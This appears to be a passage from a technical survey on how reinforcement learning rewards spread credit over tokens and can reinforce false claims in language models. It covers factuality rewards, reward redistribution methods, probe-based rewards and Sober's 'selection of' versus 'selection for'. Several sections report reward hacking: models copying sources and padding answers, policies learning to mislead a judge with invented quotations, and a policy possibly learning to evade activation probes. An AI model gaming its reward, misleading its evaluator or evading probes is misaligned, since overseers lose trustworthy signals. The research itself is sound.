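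A verifier's random errors can average out over many answers, but its consistent errors accumulate. The factuality model used by Wu and colleagues classified 77.8% of sentences correctly, and it often misclassified sentences that rephrased a passage instead of copying it. If a verifier regularly rejects accurate paraphrases, training will favour sentences copied from the source.

### Rewards for copying and padding

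A model can raise its reward by copying even when the verifier is fairly accurate, because copied sentences are rarely unsupported. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions from retrieved passages. Depending on the dataset, sentences the models wrote themselves were 2.3 to 4.4 times as likely to lack support as sentences they copied. When the researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO to raise the share of supported sentences, the reward rose from 87.1% to 98.9%. The share of copied text rose from 38.8% to 72.8%, and the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. The answers also became less useful, as exact matches to the reference answers fell from 45.5% to 27.6%.

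With whole-response credit, GRPO reinforced copied sentences almost as often as supported sentences that the model had written itself and that went beyond the question. Among sentences whose probability changed, it reinforced 72.0% of the first kind and 75.5% of the second. When each sentence was instead rewarded separately for being supported, the models still copied more than before training, because copied sentences earn that reward too.

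Pham and colleagues therefore also changed the criteria for the reward. In their method, Authored-Sentence Credit, a sentence earns credit only if the passages support it, most of it isn't copied, and it says more than the question implies. The method compares each sentence's credit with the average for all sentences in the eight answers to the same question. A sentence without credit gets a negative advantage whenever another sentence in the group earns credit, however good the rest of its answer is.

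Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, the median error rate for sentences the models wrote themselves fell by 38%, and the number of these sentences that were supported rose by 46%. Human annotators judged 24.8% of the sentences in Llama-3.1-8B's answers unsupported after training, compared with 33.2% before.

They also kept the new credit rule but went back to giving every sentence in an answer the same advantage. Averaged over five datasets, Qwen3.5-9B's error rate fell from 4.7% before training to 4.0% with equal advantages and 2.9% with sentence-level ones. The model wrote slightly more supported sentences of its own with equal advantages (3.3 per answer) than with sentence-level ones (3.0). Sentence-level advantages therefore helped accuracy more than content, the reverse of BALTO's result on financial questions.

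A reward for the share of supported claims also encourages padding, which needs a separate fix. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical language model, describes countering it by grouping similar claims and giving more weight to those most relevant to the answer.

*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) charges a fixed cost for each claim instead. If $z_k$ is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, an answer with $N$ claims earns

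$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} (z_k - \epsilon),$$

and training applies this reward only to the tokens that state claims. Adding a claim pays on average only if its chance of being true is greater than $\epsilon$, which discourages guesses. It doesn't discourage padding with obvious truths, since each of those still earns $1-\epsilon$. The method therefore also scores relevance, and gives the whole answer −1 if that score is too low.

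## Can credit be spread over tokens without checking each claim against evidence?

Reward redistribution divides one whole-response score among the tokens without checking any claims. In several experiments it has made PPO training faster or more stable, but it can't reveal an error that isn't reflected in the score. Two methods from 2026 use information beyond the score. MRTPO uses the information behind each reward to find the tokens it concerns, and *Features as Rewards* looks for signs of fabrication in the model's internal activity.

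### Dividing a score of 0.8

PPO usually places the whole reward on the last token. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called Attention Based Credit, which divides the reward among the response's tokens. The reward model is a transformer, which combines information from many tokens by giving each one an attention weight. The method takes these weights from the last layer and scales them to add up to 1 over the response, so a token with 2% of the attention gets 2% of the score. This takes almost no extra computation, because the reward model calculates the weights anyway.

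Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, use the reward model to score every partial response, and credit each token with the change it makes:

$$\tilde r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{<t}).$$

An earlier version of the paper called this method R3HF. An anonymous version, *Redistributing Token-Level Rewards from Sequence-Level Feedback*, gives an example with a score of 0.8. The prompt is a question about whether Walt Disney was the original creator of Mickey Mouse, and the response begins with "Yes". That word gets 0.40, while the other tokens get between −0.02 and 0.10. The most credit therefore goes to a half-truth, since Disney created the character with the animator Ub Iwerks.

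*SCAR* (2025) uses Shapley values from game theory to credit each piece of text with its average contribution to the score. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, argue that single tokens are too small a unit for judgements people made about whole responses. Their method first divides the score among sentences. For each sentence, it makes up to three versions, each with one word removed, measures how the score changes, and turns the changes into shares with a bargaining formula. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

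Suppose the biography of Marie Curie scores 0.8 and would have scored the same with the correct year of death. The shares in this table are invented, but they follow each method's rules.

| Method | Treatment of "1936" | Reward for "1936" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | The last token gets the whole score | 0 |
| Attention Based Credit | The year has 2% of the attention | +0.016 |
| RED | The predicted score is 0.7 before and after the year | 0 |
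| S2T-RLHF | The sentence gets 10% of the score, and the year gets 30% of that | +0.024 |

None of the methods penalises the date. The small positive rewards don't necessarily reinforce it either, because 1934 might have received the same reward.

The methods differ more when the reward model partly detects the error. Suppose the biography would have scored 0.85 with the correct year. RED can then give the wrong year a negative reward, as an accurate value model would in ordinary PPO. Chan and colleagues' method divides the reward using attention weights, which are never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the total. If the reward model attends strongly to the wrong year, that year gets a larger positive reward. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats good and bad parts of a response alike. The shares in S2T-RLHF are never negative either.

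RED has a weakness of its own. Developers train reward models on finished responses, so the scores for half-finished sentences may be unreliable.

### When the best policy stays the same

Changing the rewards for individual tokens could change what the model learns to do. To rule this out, Chan and colleagues rely on a theorem by Andrew Ng and colleagues about *potential-based shaping*. A potential $\Phi(s)$ is a number attached to each situation $s$, here the prompt and the text so far. When the next token turns $s$ into $s'$, the shaping adds the reward

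$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards, set to 1 here. Over a whole response, the potentials in between cancel, which leaves the last one minus the first. If every finished response has a potential of zero, the sum depends only on the prompt. All responses to that prompt then gain or lose the same amount, so the best policy stays the same.

RED fits this pattern if the potential of an unfinished response is its predicted score. The rewards for a response then add up to $R(x,y) - R(x)$, where $R(x)$ is the score for the prompt alone. The rewards from token $t$ onwards add up to

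$$R(x, y) - R(x, y_{<t}).$$

The second term doesn't depend on token $t$, so it is a baseline. In the example, the year gets 0.8 − 0.7 = +0.1 whether it is 1936 or 1934, and the average push on each is still zero. RED can therefore only make updates less noisy. With PPO this holds only approximately, because PPO mixes these sums with the value model's predictions.

Attention Based Credit also leaves the best policy unchanged, since its rewards add up to the original score. But it can make that policy harder to find. The rewards for early tokens depend on the final score, which later tokens influence, whereas PPO credits a token only with rewards from that point on. If the last sentence of a biography has 10% of the attention, an error there that lowers the score by 0.1 lowers that sentence's reward by only about 0.01 and the rewards for earlier tokens by about 0.09 in total. The proof avoids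 this problem by assuming that the text so far already determines the final score.

S2T-RLHF departs further from the theorem. In practice it multiplies the response's advantage $A$ by a factor for each token:

$$A_t = A\,\big[(1-\lambda) + \lambda\,\mathrm{clip}(w_t/\bar w)\big].$$

Here $w_t$ is the token's share, $\bar w$ is the average share, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adjustment, and clipping limits extreme values. This method can reinforce a claim that contributes nothing to the reward.

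Suppose that after a good opening the model gives an exact year half the time and a vague phrase the other half, and the advantage averages +0.3 in both cases. If the credit factor multiplies the advantage by 1.5 for the year and 0.5 for the phrase, the year's logit gains an average of 0.5 × (0.45 − 0.30) = 0.075 per sample, before scaling by the learning rate. With equal credit, it would gain nothing. After a bad opening, where the advantage averages below zero, the year's logit falls instead. A baseline that accounted for the quality of the opening would remove both effects, but a single average over all responses would not.

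### What redistribution gains

Chan and colleagues compared three ways of placing the same total reward in PPO training. A small GPT-2 model wrote positive film reviews, a 6-billion-parameter model summarised Reddit posts, and a 7-billion-parameter model answered single requests. The table shows the average reward during training.

| Task | All on the last token | Spread evenly | Spread by attention |
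|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

On film reviews, Attention Based Credit reached ordinary training's best reward in less than half the steps. In dialogue, an automated judge preferred its responses 69% of the time. But spreading the reward evenly over the tokens achieved most of the gain in dialogue, although it doesn't identify which tokens mattered. When the researchers lengthened the film reviews, up to 140 to 160 tokens, ordinary training often failed, while spreading the reward evenly remained stable.

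Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving PPO's value model earlier rewards to learn from. GRPO has no value model, so it has less to gain from spreading the reward evenly over tokens.

An experiment with RED supports this explanation. Li and colleagues added random noise to each token's reward and adjusted the last token's reward to keep the total the same. Even when the noise varied as much as the rewards, the method still worked better than giving a single reward at the end.

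The paper also compares RED with ordinary PPO on general questions. In the table, GPT-4's net preference is the percentage of responses it judged better than the responses from the model before reinforcement learning, minus the percentage it judged worse.

| Starting model | Reward with PPO | Reward with RED | Net preference with PPO | Net preference with RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 1.5 | 3.5 | +2.0 | +39.0 |
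| Llama 3 8B | 4.0 | 5.6 | +12.5 | +13.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.2 | 4.5 | +6.5 | +5.0 |

RED raised the reward for all three models, but GPT-4's net preference rose substantially only for the oldest. Training that raises a score more efficiently also exploits the score's flaws more efficiently, a risk that Chan and colleagues mention but do not fully explore. Attention Based Credit did worse than ordinary PPO in this experiment, with a reward of −0.4 for LLaMA-7B and 2.5 for Llama 3.

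Chen and colleagues found that training was steadier with S2T-RLHF than with the token-level methods. In one run with a high learning rate, the training reward fell below zero and stayed there for long stretches with Attention Based Credit and SCAR, but not with S2T-RLHF. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, GPT-4o-mini preferred S2T-RLHF to ordinary training in 58.1% of comparisons and preferred ordinary training in 28.4%. Against SCAR, the figures were 45.6% and 35.3%.

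The evidence that S2T-RLHF makes training more stable is less convincing. Over the first 1,000 steps, the training objective changed by an average of 0.0010 per step with S2T-RLHF and 0.0113 with ordinary training, but the reported spread around each average was several times larger than the average. Each step also took 81.5% longer with S2T-RLHF, mainly because the reward model had to score all the altered sentences.

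These experiments measured reward, preference and harmlessness, but not whether the responses became more accurate. Chen and colleagues state that redistribution can't correct errors in the reward model and may pass them on to the policy.

### Finding the tokens behind each reward

Some tasks have several verifiers, each with its own reward. A model that turns questions into database queries may get one reward for the right format, one for a query that runs and one for the correct result. A variant of GRPO called GDPO normalises each reward separately, adds up the advantages and gives every token the sum. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows a response in which only the selected column was wrong. The credit from the other rewards outweighed the penalty for the wrong result, so GDPO reinforced the entire query, including the wrong column.

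The MRTPO method uses the information behind each reward. For database queries, this is a description of the format, any error message from the database, and a reference query with the correct result. The model processes its response again with all this information in the prompt, then once more for each reward with that reward's information removed. These passes generate no new text; the software only compares the model's next-token predictions at each position. If removing the reference query sharply changes the prediction at a column name, the reward for the correct result probably depends on that name.

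The distance $q_{k,t}$ between the two predictions runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they have nothing in common. With $\bar q_k$ for its average over the response, the advantage from reward $k$ is multiplied at token $t$ by

$$w_{k,t} = (1-\beta) + \beta\,\frac{q_{k,t}}{\bar q_k}.$$

Zhai and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5, so every token keeps at least half of each advantage.

Suppose the advantages are +0.4 for the format, +0.6 for a query that runs and −0.7 for the wrong result. GDPO gives every token their sum, +0.3. If the column name has no relevance to the format, average relevance to whether the query runs, and five times the average relevance to the result, MRTPO weights the three advantages by 0.5, 1 and 3. The column name then gets 0.2 + 0.6 − 2.1 = −1.3, before a final rescaling and a limit on how much credit can move.

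MRTPO averaged 68.6% accuracy on six sets of database questions with a 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 67.3% for GDPO, and 73.2% with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 71.6%. On IFBench, which tests whether models follow unfamiliar instructions, two other models gained 2.4 and 3.2 points. On a tool-calling task, final accuracy was close to GDPO's, but the model learned the format much sooner, using it correctly in 97% of cases after ten training steps, compared with 2% under GDPO.

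The improvement depended on which tokens received the credit. When Zhai and colleagues shuffled the weights within each response, the larger model's accuracy on database questions fell to 71.0%, slightly below GDPO's. Using one set of weights for all the rewards gave 72.6%, so separate weights for each reward also helped. MRTPO made each training step 10 to 20% longer.

MRTPO helps less with an incidental false claim. If none of the verifiers' information affects the prediction at that claim, MRTPO halves the training signal there, which reduces the noise but adds no penalty for the claim being false.

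Identifying a token as relevant also doesn't establish whether it is right. MRTPO uses the same weights for positive and negative advantages. If a year of death for Curie was weighted as highly relevant based on a reference biography, and a response with the wrong year still received a positive advantage, the wrong year would get extra positive credit. BALTO avoids this because its evaluator marks the specific words that are wrong.

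### Reading likely fabrications from the model's activations

A model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, can contain signs that a claim is probably false. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B-IT using such signs, which they detected with probes, small classifiers that take activations as input.

To create training data for the probes, Gemma wrote long answers to factual questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the individual claims and checked them with web search. One probe learned from these labels to locate claims, and another learned to estimate whether each claim was fabricated. The method therefore needs evidence to train the probes, but it doesn't need a new search for every claim during reinforcement learning.

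When the second probe flags a claim, the model considers it separately and maintains, retracts or corrects it. Two more probes, trained on Gemini's grades, estimate whether a retraction or correction dealt with the error. The reward is this estimate multiplied by ratings of whether the text is legible and on topic. In one answer, the trained model called Babe Ruth a 12-time World Series champion, then added that he had won seven.

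The reward applies to the model's response to a flagged claim, not to the tokens of the original claim. The first version of an answer can improve only because the same parameters generate both it and the response.

With the full system, the model hallucinated 58% less than the original. Prasad and colleagues divide this reduction into three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
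|---|---|
| Fewer fabrications in the model's ordinary answers | 10 |
| More accurate text after earlier corrections in the same answer | 35 |
| Retractions and corrections of the flagged claims themselves | 13 |

These figures include the effect of choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction. The original model achieved a reduction of about 31% with the same monitoring and with corrections inserted into its answers. Much of the reported reduction therefore comes from checking and correcting answers as the model writes them, without reinforcement learning.

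The 10% reduction in ordinary answers is the best measure of what the model learned to avoid. The model averaged 63.4 claims per answer after training and 63.6 before, so the reduction did not come from making fewer claims. The binary factual reward achieved a 39% reduction with Qwen3-8B, but on a different test and partly because the model made fewer claims.

In the trained model's answers, the probes caught only 56% of the fabrications, and about 85% of the claims they flagged were fabricated. Of the fabrications they caught, the model corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the rest. Probes may be particularly weak against misconceptions that a model has learned firmly, because its activations might then show little uncertainty.

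Their main advantage is cost. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing rewards for the first 300 training steps, and estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000.

### Does training wear the signal out?

A model trained against a probe might learn to change its activations so that the probe no longer detects fabrications, even though the model still produces them. Developers could then no longer use the probe to reward or monitor the model.

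Prasad and colleagues guarded against this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the trained model's text. The trained model therefore can't increase its reward by changing its activations without also changing its text. It could still learn wording that the probes score incorrectly, just as policies trained on step scores learned to write "Thank you".

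They found little sign of either problem. Gemini graded the results independently of the probes, and the share of retractions and corrections it graded as successful rose during training, so the model was improving at the task and not just at scoring well on the probes. The researchers also ran the reward probes on the trained model's own activations and used them to choose among 32 corrections. The success rates were nearly the same as when the probes ran on the frozen copy, although the researchers tested this on only one training run.

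The probes that flag claims also still worked on the trained model, but this is weaker evidence because training never rewarded the model for satisfying or evading them.

Training lasted only 360 steps, and Prasad and colleagues say that further optimisation might still teach the model to evade the probes. The policy that learned to write "Thank you" did not begin to exploit its reward model until around update 270. Gemini supplied the training labels and the final grades, so errors it makes consistently could go undetected, though the researchers checked samples by hand.

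## Was the false claim selected for being false?

In most of the cases described so far, training made a false claim more common for reasons unrelated to its being false. The clearest exception is a response that is rewarded because it leads the judge to believe something false. Sober's distinction between selection of a trait and selection for it separates these cases and helps predict whether a false claim will return after developers remove it.

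### Green balls and small balls

Sober explained the distinction between "selection of" and "selection for" in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) with his young son's toy. Discs with round holes sit one above another in a closed cylinder, and the holes get smaller towards the bottom. When someone shakes the toy, only the smallest balls fall all the way down. *From Toys to Games* (Luque, 2016) describes these balls as the green ones. There is selection of green balls, but the selection is for smallness, because the balls reached the bottom by being small.

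Sober (2008) defines "selection for" and "selection of" in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*. There is selection for a trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. There is selection of a trait if organisms that have it do better on average than those that lack it, whatever the reason.

For training, we can replace organisms with responses and reproduction with reward. In the earlier two-choice model, useful content U earned the reward. When the false claim F tended to follow U, 67% of responses with F succeeded, compared with 43% of those without it, so there was selection of F. But there was no selection for F, because it came after U had already determined the reward. When F was independent of U, responses did equally well with and without F, so there was no selection of F either.

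Even if a claim raises the reward, many of its properties could be responsible. A wrong date, for example, is exact and confident as well as false. Sober points out that whether there is "selection for" a trait depends on how the trait is described. In the toy, which sorts balls by size, the small balls are also the only green ones, yet there is selection for small balls and not for green ones. Similarly, a reward can select for exact dates without selecting for false ones, even if every exact date in a batch happens to be wrong.

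### Functions and side effects

The distinction matters because, according to the selected-effects theory that Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed in the 1980s, a trait's function is roughly the effect it was selected for. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, gives three reasons to accept the theory. The theory separates functions from lucky accidents. A nose helps a person breathe and also holds up glasses, but only breathing is its function. It also explains why a trait exists, as when biologists say that zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. Finally, it makes sense of malfunction, because a trait's function depends on its history, so a trait can have a function it can no longer perform.

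A false claim that was reinforced only because it appeared in a rewarded response does not have the function of misleading anyone. Similarly, the sound of a heartbeat accompanies the pumping of blood but is not why hearts evolved. A biography that says Marie Curie died in 1936 may well mislead a reader, but the model writes 1936 because it had only partly learned the date and the reward favoured detailed biographies.

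A claim can have this function without reflecting an intention to mislead. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, notes that a heart has a function but is not an agent. He argues that reinforcement learning can also produce goals, because it is sensitive to how an output helps to bring about later rewards. What the reward favoured therefore doesn't establish whether a particular model has a goal of deceiving its judge. The training software applies the reward, so the policy doesn't need to want it or even represent it.

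Butlin also writes that reinforcement learning repeats only actions whose effects contribute to reward. When the reward is for the whole response, this is at best true of the average update, not of every update.

### What each reward selects for

| How the false claim becomes more common | What the reward selects for |
|---|---|
| By chance | Useful content elsewhere in the response |
| By accompanying useful content | The useful content |
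| By sharing parameters with useful content | The useful content |
| By making a right answer easier to reach | Reaching the right answer |
| By giving the judge more detail | Detail |
| By convincing the judge of something false | Misleading the judge |

A solver that wrongly assumes a triangle is right-angled may reach the correct answer more often because this simplifies the calculation, so training selects for the assumption. An answer checker evaluates only the final answer, so the assumption's function is not to mislead.

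In the price problem with cancelling errors, only the false sum "80 + 14 = 92" earns the reward after the first mistake. But if the model had correctly written 12 instead of 14, the true sum "80 + 12 = 92" would have earned the same reward. The reward selects for arriving at 92, and the earlier mistake makes that step false. So a reward can favour a false statement over a true one even when the false statement misleads no one.

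A judge that rewards detail favours exact dates whether or not they are correct. Misleading the judge helps explain the reward only if the reward depends on the judge accepting something false. The experiments by Wen, Zhong and colleagues came close to meeting this condition, because their reward models could not check quotations. If the model argues for a wrong answer, the passage it quotes from may contain nothing that supports the answer as well as an invented quotation would.

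The same habit can also earn reward when the answer is right, because false evidence can persuade the judge of a true conclusion. The most general description is therefore that training selects for convincing the judge, which means misleading it whenever the answer is wrong.

### Replacing the false claim with a true one

There is a direct test of whether a reward favours a claim for being false. Take a response that contains the claim, replace the claim with a true one that is equally detailed and confident, leave the rest unchanged, and score both versions. Repeating this for many responses gives the average difference

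$$D = \mathbb{E}\big[r(y_{\text{false}}) - r(y_{\text{true}})\big].$$

If $D$ is zero, being false did not affect the reward. If it is negative, the true version received a higher reward. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* includes one such comparison, in which correcting an error raised the judge's score by only 0.1.

The difference also determines how training changes the claim's probability. Suppose that the model chooses only between the two versions, picks the false one with probability $p$, and writes the same text afterwards in either case. The expected reward after the false version is then $(1-p)D$ above the average, so the false version's logit changes by an average of

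$$p(1-p)D$$

per sample, before scaling by the learning rate. With $p = 0.3$ and $D = 0.2$, this gives 0.042, the same as in the earlier example of a judge that adds 0.2 for a false claim.

A positive $D$ alone doesn't establish that the claim earned reward by misleading the judge. Two more versions help test this, one without the claim and one in which the judge is told the claim is false. The scores in this table are invented.

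| Version of the response | Judge that rewards detail | Judge that can't check quotations |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| True claim, equally detailed and confident | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| No claim, or a vague one | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| False claim, and the judge knows it is false | 0.65 | 0.30 |

The judge that rewards detail gives 0.10 for an exact claim and nothing extra if the claim is false. The judge that can't check quotations gives an invented quotation 0.20 more than a real one, and that advantage disappears once the judge is given the truth. If the advantage had remained, the judge might just have been rewarding a livelier story. The drop after the correction means little by itself, because the judge that rewards detail also lowers its score when it is told of an error.

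Leaving the rest of the response unchanged hides any effect the false claim has on the reward through later text. If an outcome reward checks only the final answer, replacing the false assumption about the triangle can't change the score, because the answer stays the same. Researchers can measure such effects by sampling continuations from each version and comparing their average rewards, as *VinePPO* does for reasoning steps.

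Rewording a claim to change whether it is true also changes something else about it. The years 1934 and 1936 differ very little, but a real quotation and an invented one may differ in length, vocabulary and tone. Testing many claims, and also replacing true claims with false ones, averages out some of these differences. If the verifier compares the response with documents, a cleaner method is to leave the response unchanged and edit the documents so that they support the claim. Any change in the score then comes from the edited documents.

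### Does the claim come back?

Suppose developers remove F from the two-choice model with targeted fine-tuning, then resume training with the same reward. The table gives the average reward before and after the removal.

| Relation of F to the reward | Reward before | Reward after | Does F return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of U | 0.50 | 0.50 | Only by chance |
| Follows U | 0.50 | 0.50 | Only by chance |
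| Shares parameters with U | 0.50 | 0.50 | Possibly, while U is still becoming more likely |
| Makes U more likely | 0.50 | 0.43 | Yes, unless the model learns to do without it |
| Earns 0.2 from the judge | 0.56 | 0.50 | Yes |

If a false claim F was reinforced only because it appeared in rewarded responses, removing it does not lower the reward, so on average the reward on F itself does not bring it back. But because F and U share parameters, continued training on U can make F more likely again, even though F earns no reward. The return of a false claim therefore does not prove that the reward selects for it.

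After fine-tuning, a false claim can stay rare for a while even if the judge still rewards it. Suppose that fine-tuning lowers the frequency of F from 30% to 1% and the judge still adds 0.2 for it. With a learning rate of 0.1, and if the policy follows its average course, F takes about 2,600 samples to get back to 30% and only about 420 more to reach 90%. The return starts slowly because the model has to write the claim before the reward can reinforce it. If fine-tuning had lowered F to 0.1%, getting back to 30% would take about 25,000 samples. In both cases, a developer who checked after 1,000 samples would find the claim still rare. The replacement test would reveal immediately that the judge rewards the claim, because the test doesn't depend on how often the model writes it.

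The model also needs a good alternative to remove a false claim without losing reward. Under the judge that rewards detail, replacing a wrong year with the right one doesn't lower the score. But if the model can't reliably produce the right year, it can either guess, which scores 0.80, or be vague, which scores 0.70. Wrong dates will then come back, even though being wrong doesn't raise the score. To prevent this, the reward has to change. If a quarter of the model's guesses are right, the deduction for a wrong date must be more than 0.10/0.75, or about 0.13, for vagueness to score higher on average.

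### Traits that always occur together

Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini rejected Sober's distinction in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). As Luque reports their argument, if two traits always occur together, nothing in the process of natural selection determines which of them it selected for, because nature has no breeder who could know which trait matters.

Sober was responding to Fodor's earlier version of the argument, in which Fodor claimed that facts about "selection for" would require either an intelligent agent that does the selecting or general laws about which traits are fitter, and that neither exists. Sober answers that selection for a trait depends on what the trait causes, and that even when two traits always occur together, it's possible that only one of them has the effect. Fodor accepted that the structure of the sorting toy determines which property matters, and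 Sober asks why mechanisms in nature could not do the same.

Sober also disputes the claim that there are no general laws. Fodor had observed that neither being small nor being big is fitter in general. Sober replies that such generalisations leave out the environment, and that biologists have precise models once they specify it. In training, the judge is part of the environment. A judge that rewards detail may reinforce exact dates, while one that deducts for unsupported claims may discourage them.

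The objection has less force for language models than for animals, because developers can test the reward directly, much like dropping a large green ball into the toy. Even if every exact date in a training run was false, a developer can write a response with a true one and score it with the reward model, which gives exactly the reward that response would have received. Biologists can seldom create the missing combination of traits so easily.

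Querying the reward model does not explain why it prefers some responses to others. If the people who ranked its training examples preferred detailed answers, and those answers were also more often false, the reward model may have learned to favour either property. The replacement test can show which one it favours. To find out what the people preferred, researchers would have to ask them to compare the altered responses.

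The test also doesn't show what the policy learned. Suppose the reward penalizes wrong dates, but the training questions cover only famous people whose dates the model knows. The policy may learn to give only dates it knows, or to give exact dates whether or not it knows them. Both habits earn the same reward during training and produce different answers only when someone asks about an obscure person. Developers therefore have to test the model on questions about obscure people as well as testing the reward.

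### Is training a form of selection?

Another objection is that nothing reproduces when a model is trained, so "selection" may be only a metaphor. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, consider it unclear whether language models undergo the relevant kind of selection, but note that some theories require only learning. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe training as a form of artificial selection, with the important difference that mutations are random, while training adjusts a model's weights in the direction that lowers its loss.

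This difference is smaller in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, because the policy samples its responses before they are scored. The update is still directed, but it is limited by where training starts. A response that the policy never produces can't be rewarded, so a false claim that the judge would score highly may never spread. Predicting what a model will do therefore requires knowing the tendencies it had before training, as well as what the reward selects for.

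Training also differs from the sorting toy in that it doesn't filter anything out. Luque argues that natural selection doesn't have to either. In his alternative to the toy, no ball disappears. Each generation, every blue ball makes two copies of itself and every red ball makes one. If the first generation has one of each, the sixth has 243 blue and 32 red.

The ratio of blue to red grows by a factor of 1.5 each time. Similarly, a policy update that raises the logit of one token relative to another by 0.41 multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 1.5, while leaving both tokens possible.

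Garson goes further and argues that selection can create functions without any copying. He defines a trait's function as the activity that caused it to reproduce or persist better than the alternatives in a population. One of his examples is competition between synapses, the connections between neurons. If a kitten can't see through one eye from birth, most neurons in its visual cortex come to respond only to the other eye. This doesn't happen if it can't see through either eye, so disuse alone can't be the cause. The active connections displace the inactive ones, even though connections don't reproduce.

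Garson also counts learning by trial and error as a form of selection, since a reward makes one behaviour more frequent than others. Training changes a policy in a similar way. The tendency to write a certain claim in a certain context persists after training, although no particular response does.

Critics replied that this definition is too broad. Hard rocks on a beach last longer than soft ones, but it isn't the function of hardness to resist erosion. Garson first answered that the rocks don't affect one another, so they don't form a population. The critics then proposed rocks that grind against each other in a tumbler. Garson then required that the members of a population affect one another's prospects by using common resources, as two mice do when they run for the same piece of food.

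The possible continuations of a text arguably meet this condition. After "she died in", "1936" can gain probability only if other tokens lose it. But probability is a more abstract resource than food, and Garson intended the theory for biology, so applying it to a policy extends it beyond its intended scope.

Brandon Conley, one of the critics Garson discusses, does not accept functions without reproduction. He prefers Millikan's view that a new structure can inherit a function from the mechanism that produced it. On this view, if the purpose of training is to produce helpful answers, a tendency to fool the judge would be a failure of training and have no function of its own.

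*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) suggests another alternative, in which functions depend on what people design, deploy or use a system to do. It compares neural networks to Roman concrete, which lasts in seawater because of mineral structures its makers knew nothing about. Those structures had a function because they contributed to what the makers wanted. By the same reasoning, if people use a chatbot to answer factual questions, a part of it that invents convincing evidence does not have the function of misleading them, whatever the training reward favoured.

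These theories differ on whether misleading the judge can be a function, but not on what earned the reward, which is all Sober's distinction requires. A developer can run the replacement test and change the reward without settling what a function is.

### What it means for readers

If a model writes that Marie Curie died in 1936, the reader gets the wrong year regardless of why the model wrote it. Only a false claim's frequency matters for estimating how many readers encounter it. Sober makes a similar point about biology. Facts about selection *of* a trait can be enough to explain how common it becomes, while facts about selection *for* it add detail about the causes.

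Why a false claim was reinforced can still affect how easily readers notice it. When a reward selects for convincing the judge, it favours the errors that the judge fails to detect, and people with similar limits may miss them too. This fits the rise in accepted wrong answers that Wen, Zhong and colleagues found after training. Errors that were only carried along were not selected this way, but some, such as a date that is two years off, are hard to detect anyway.
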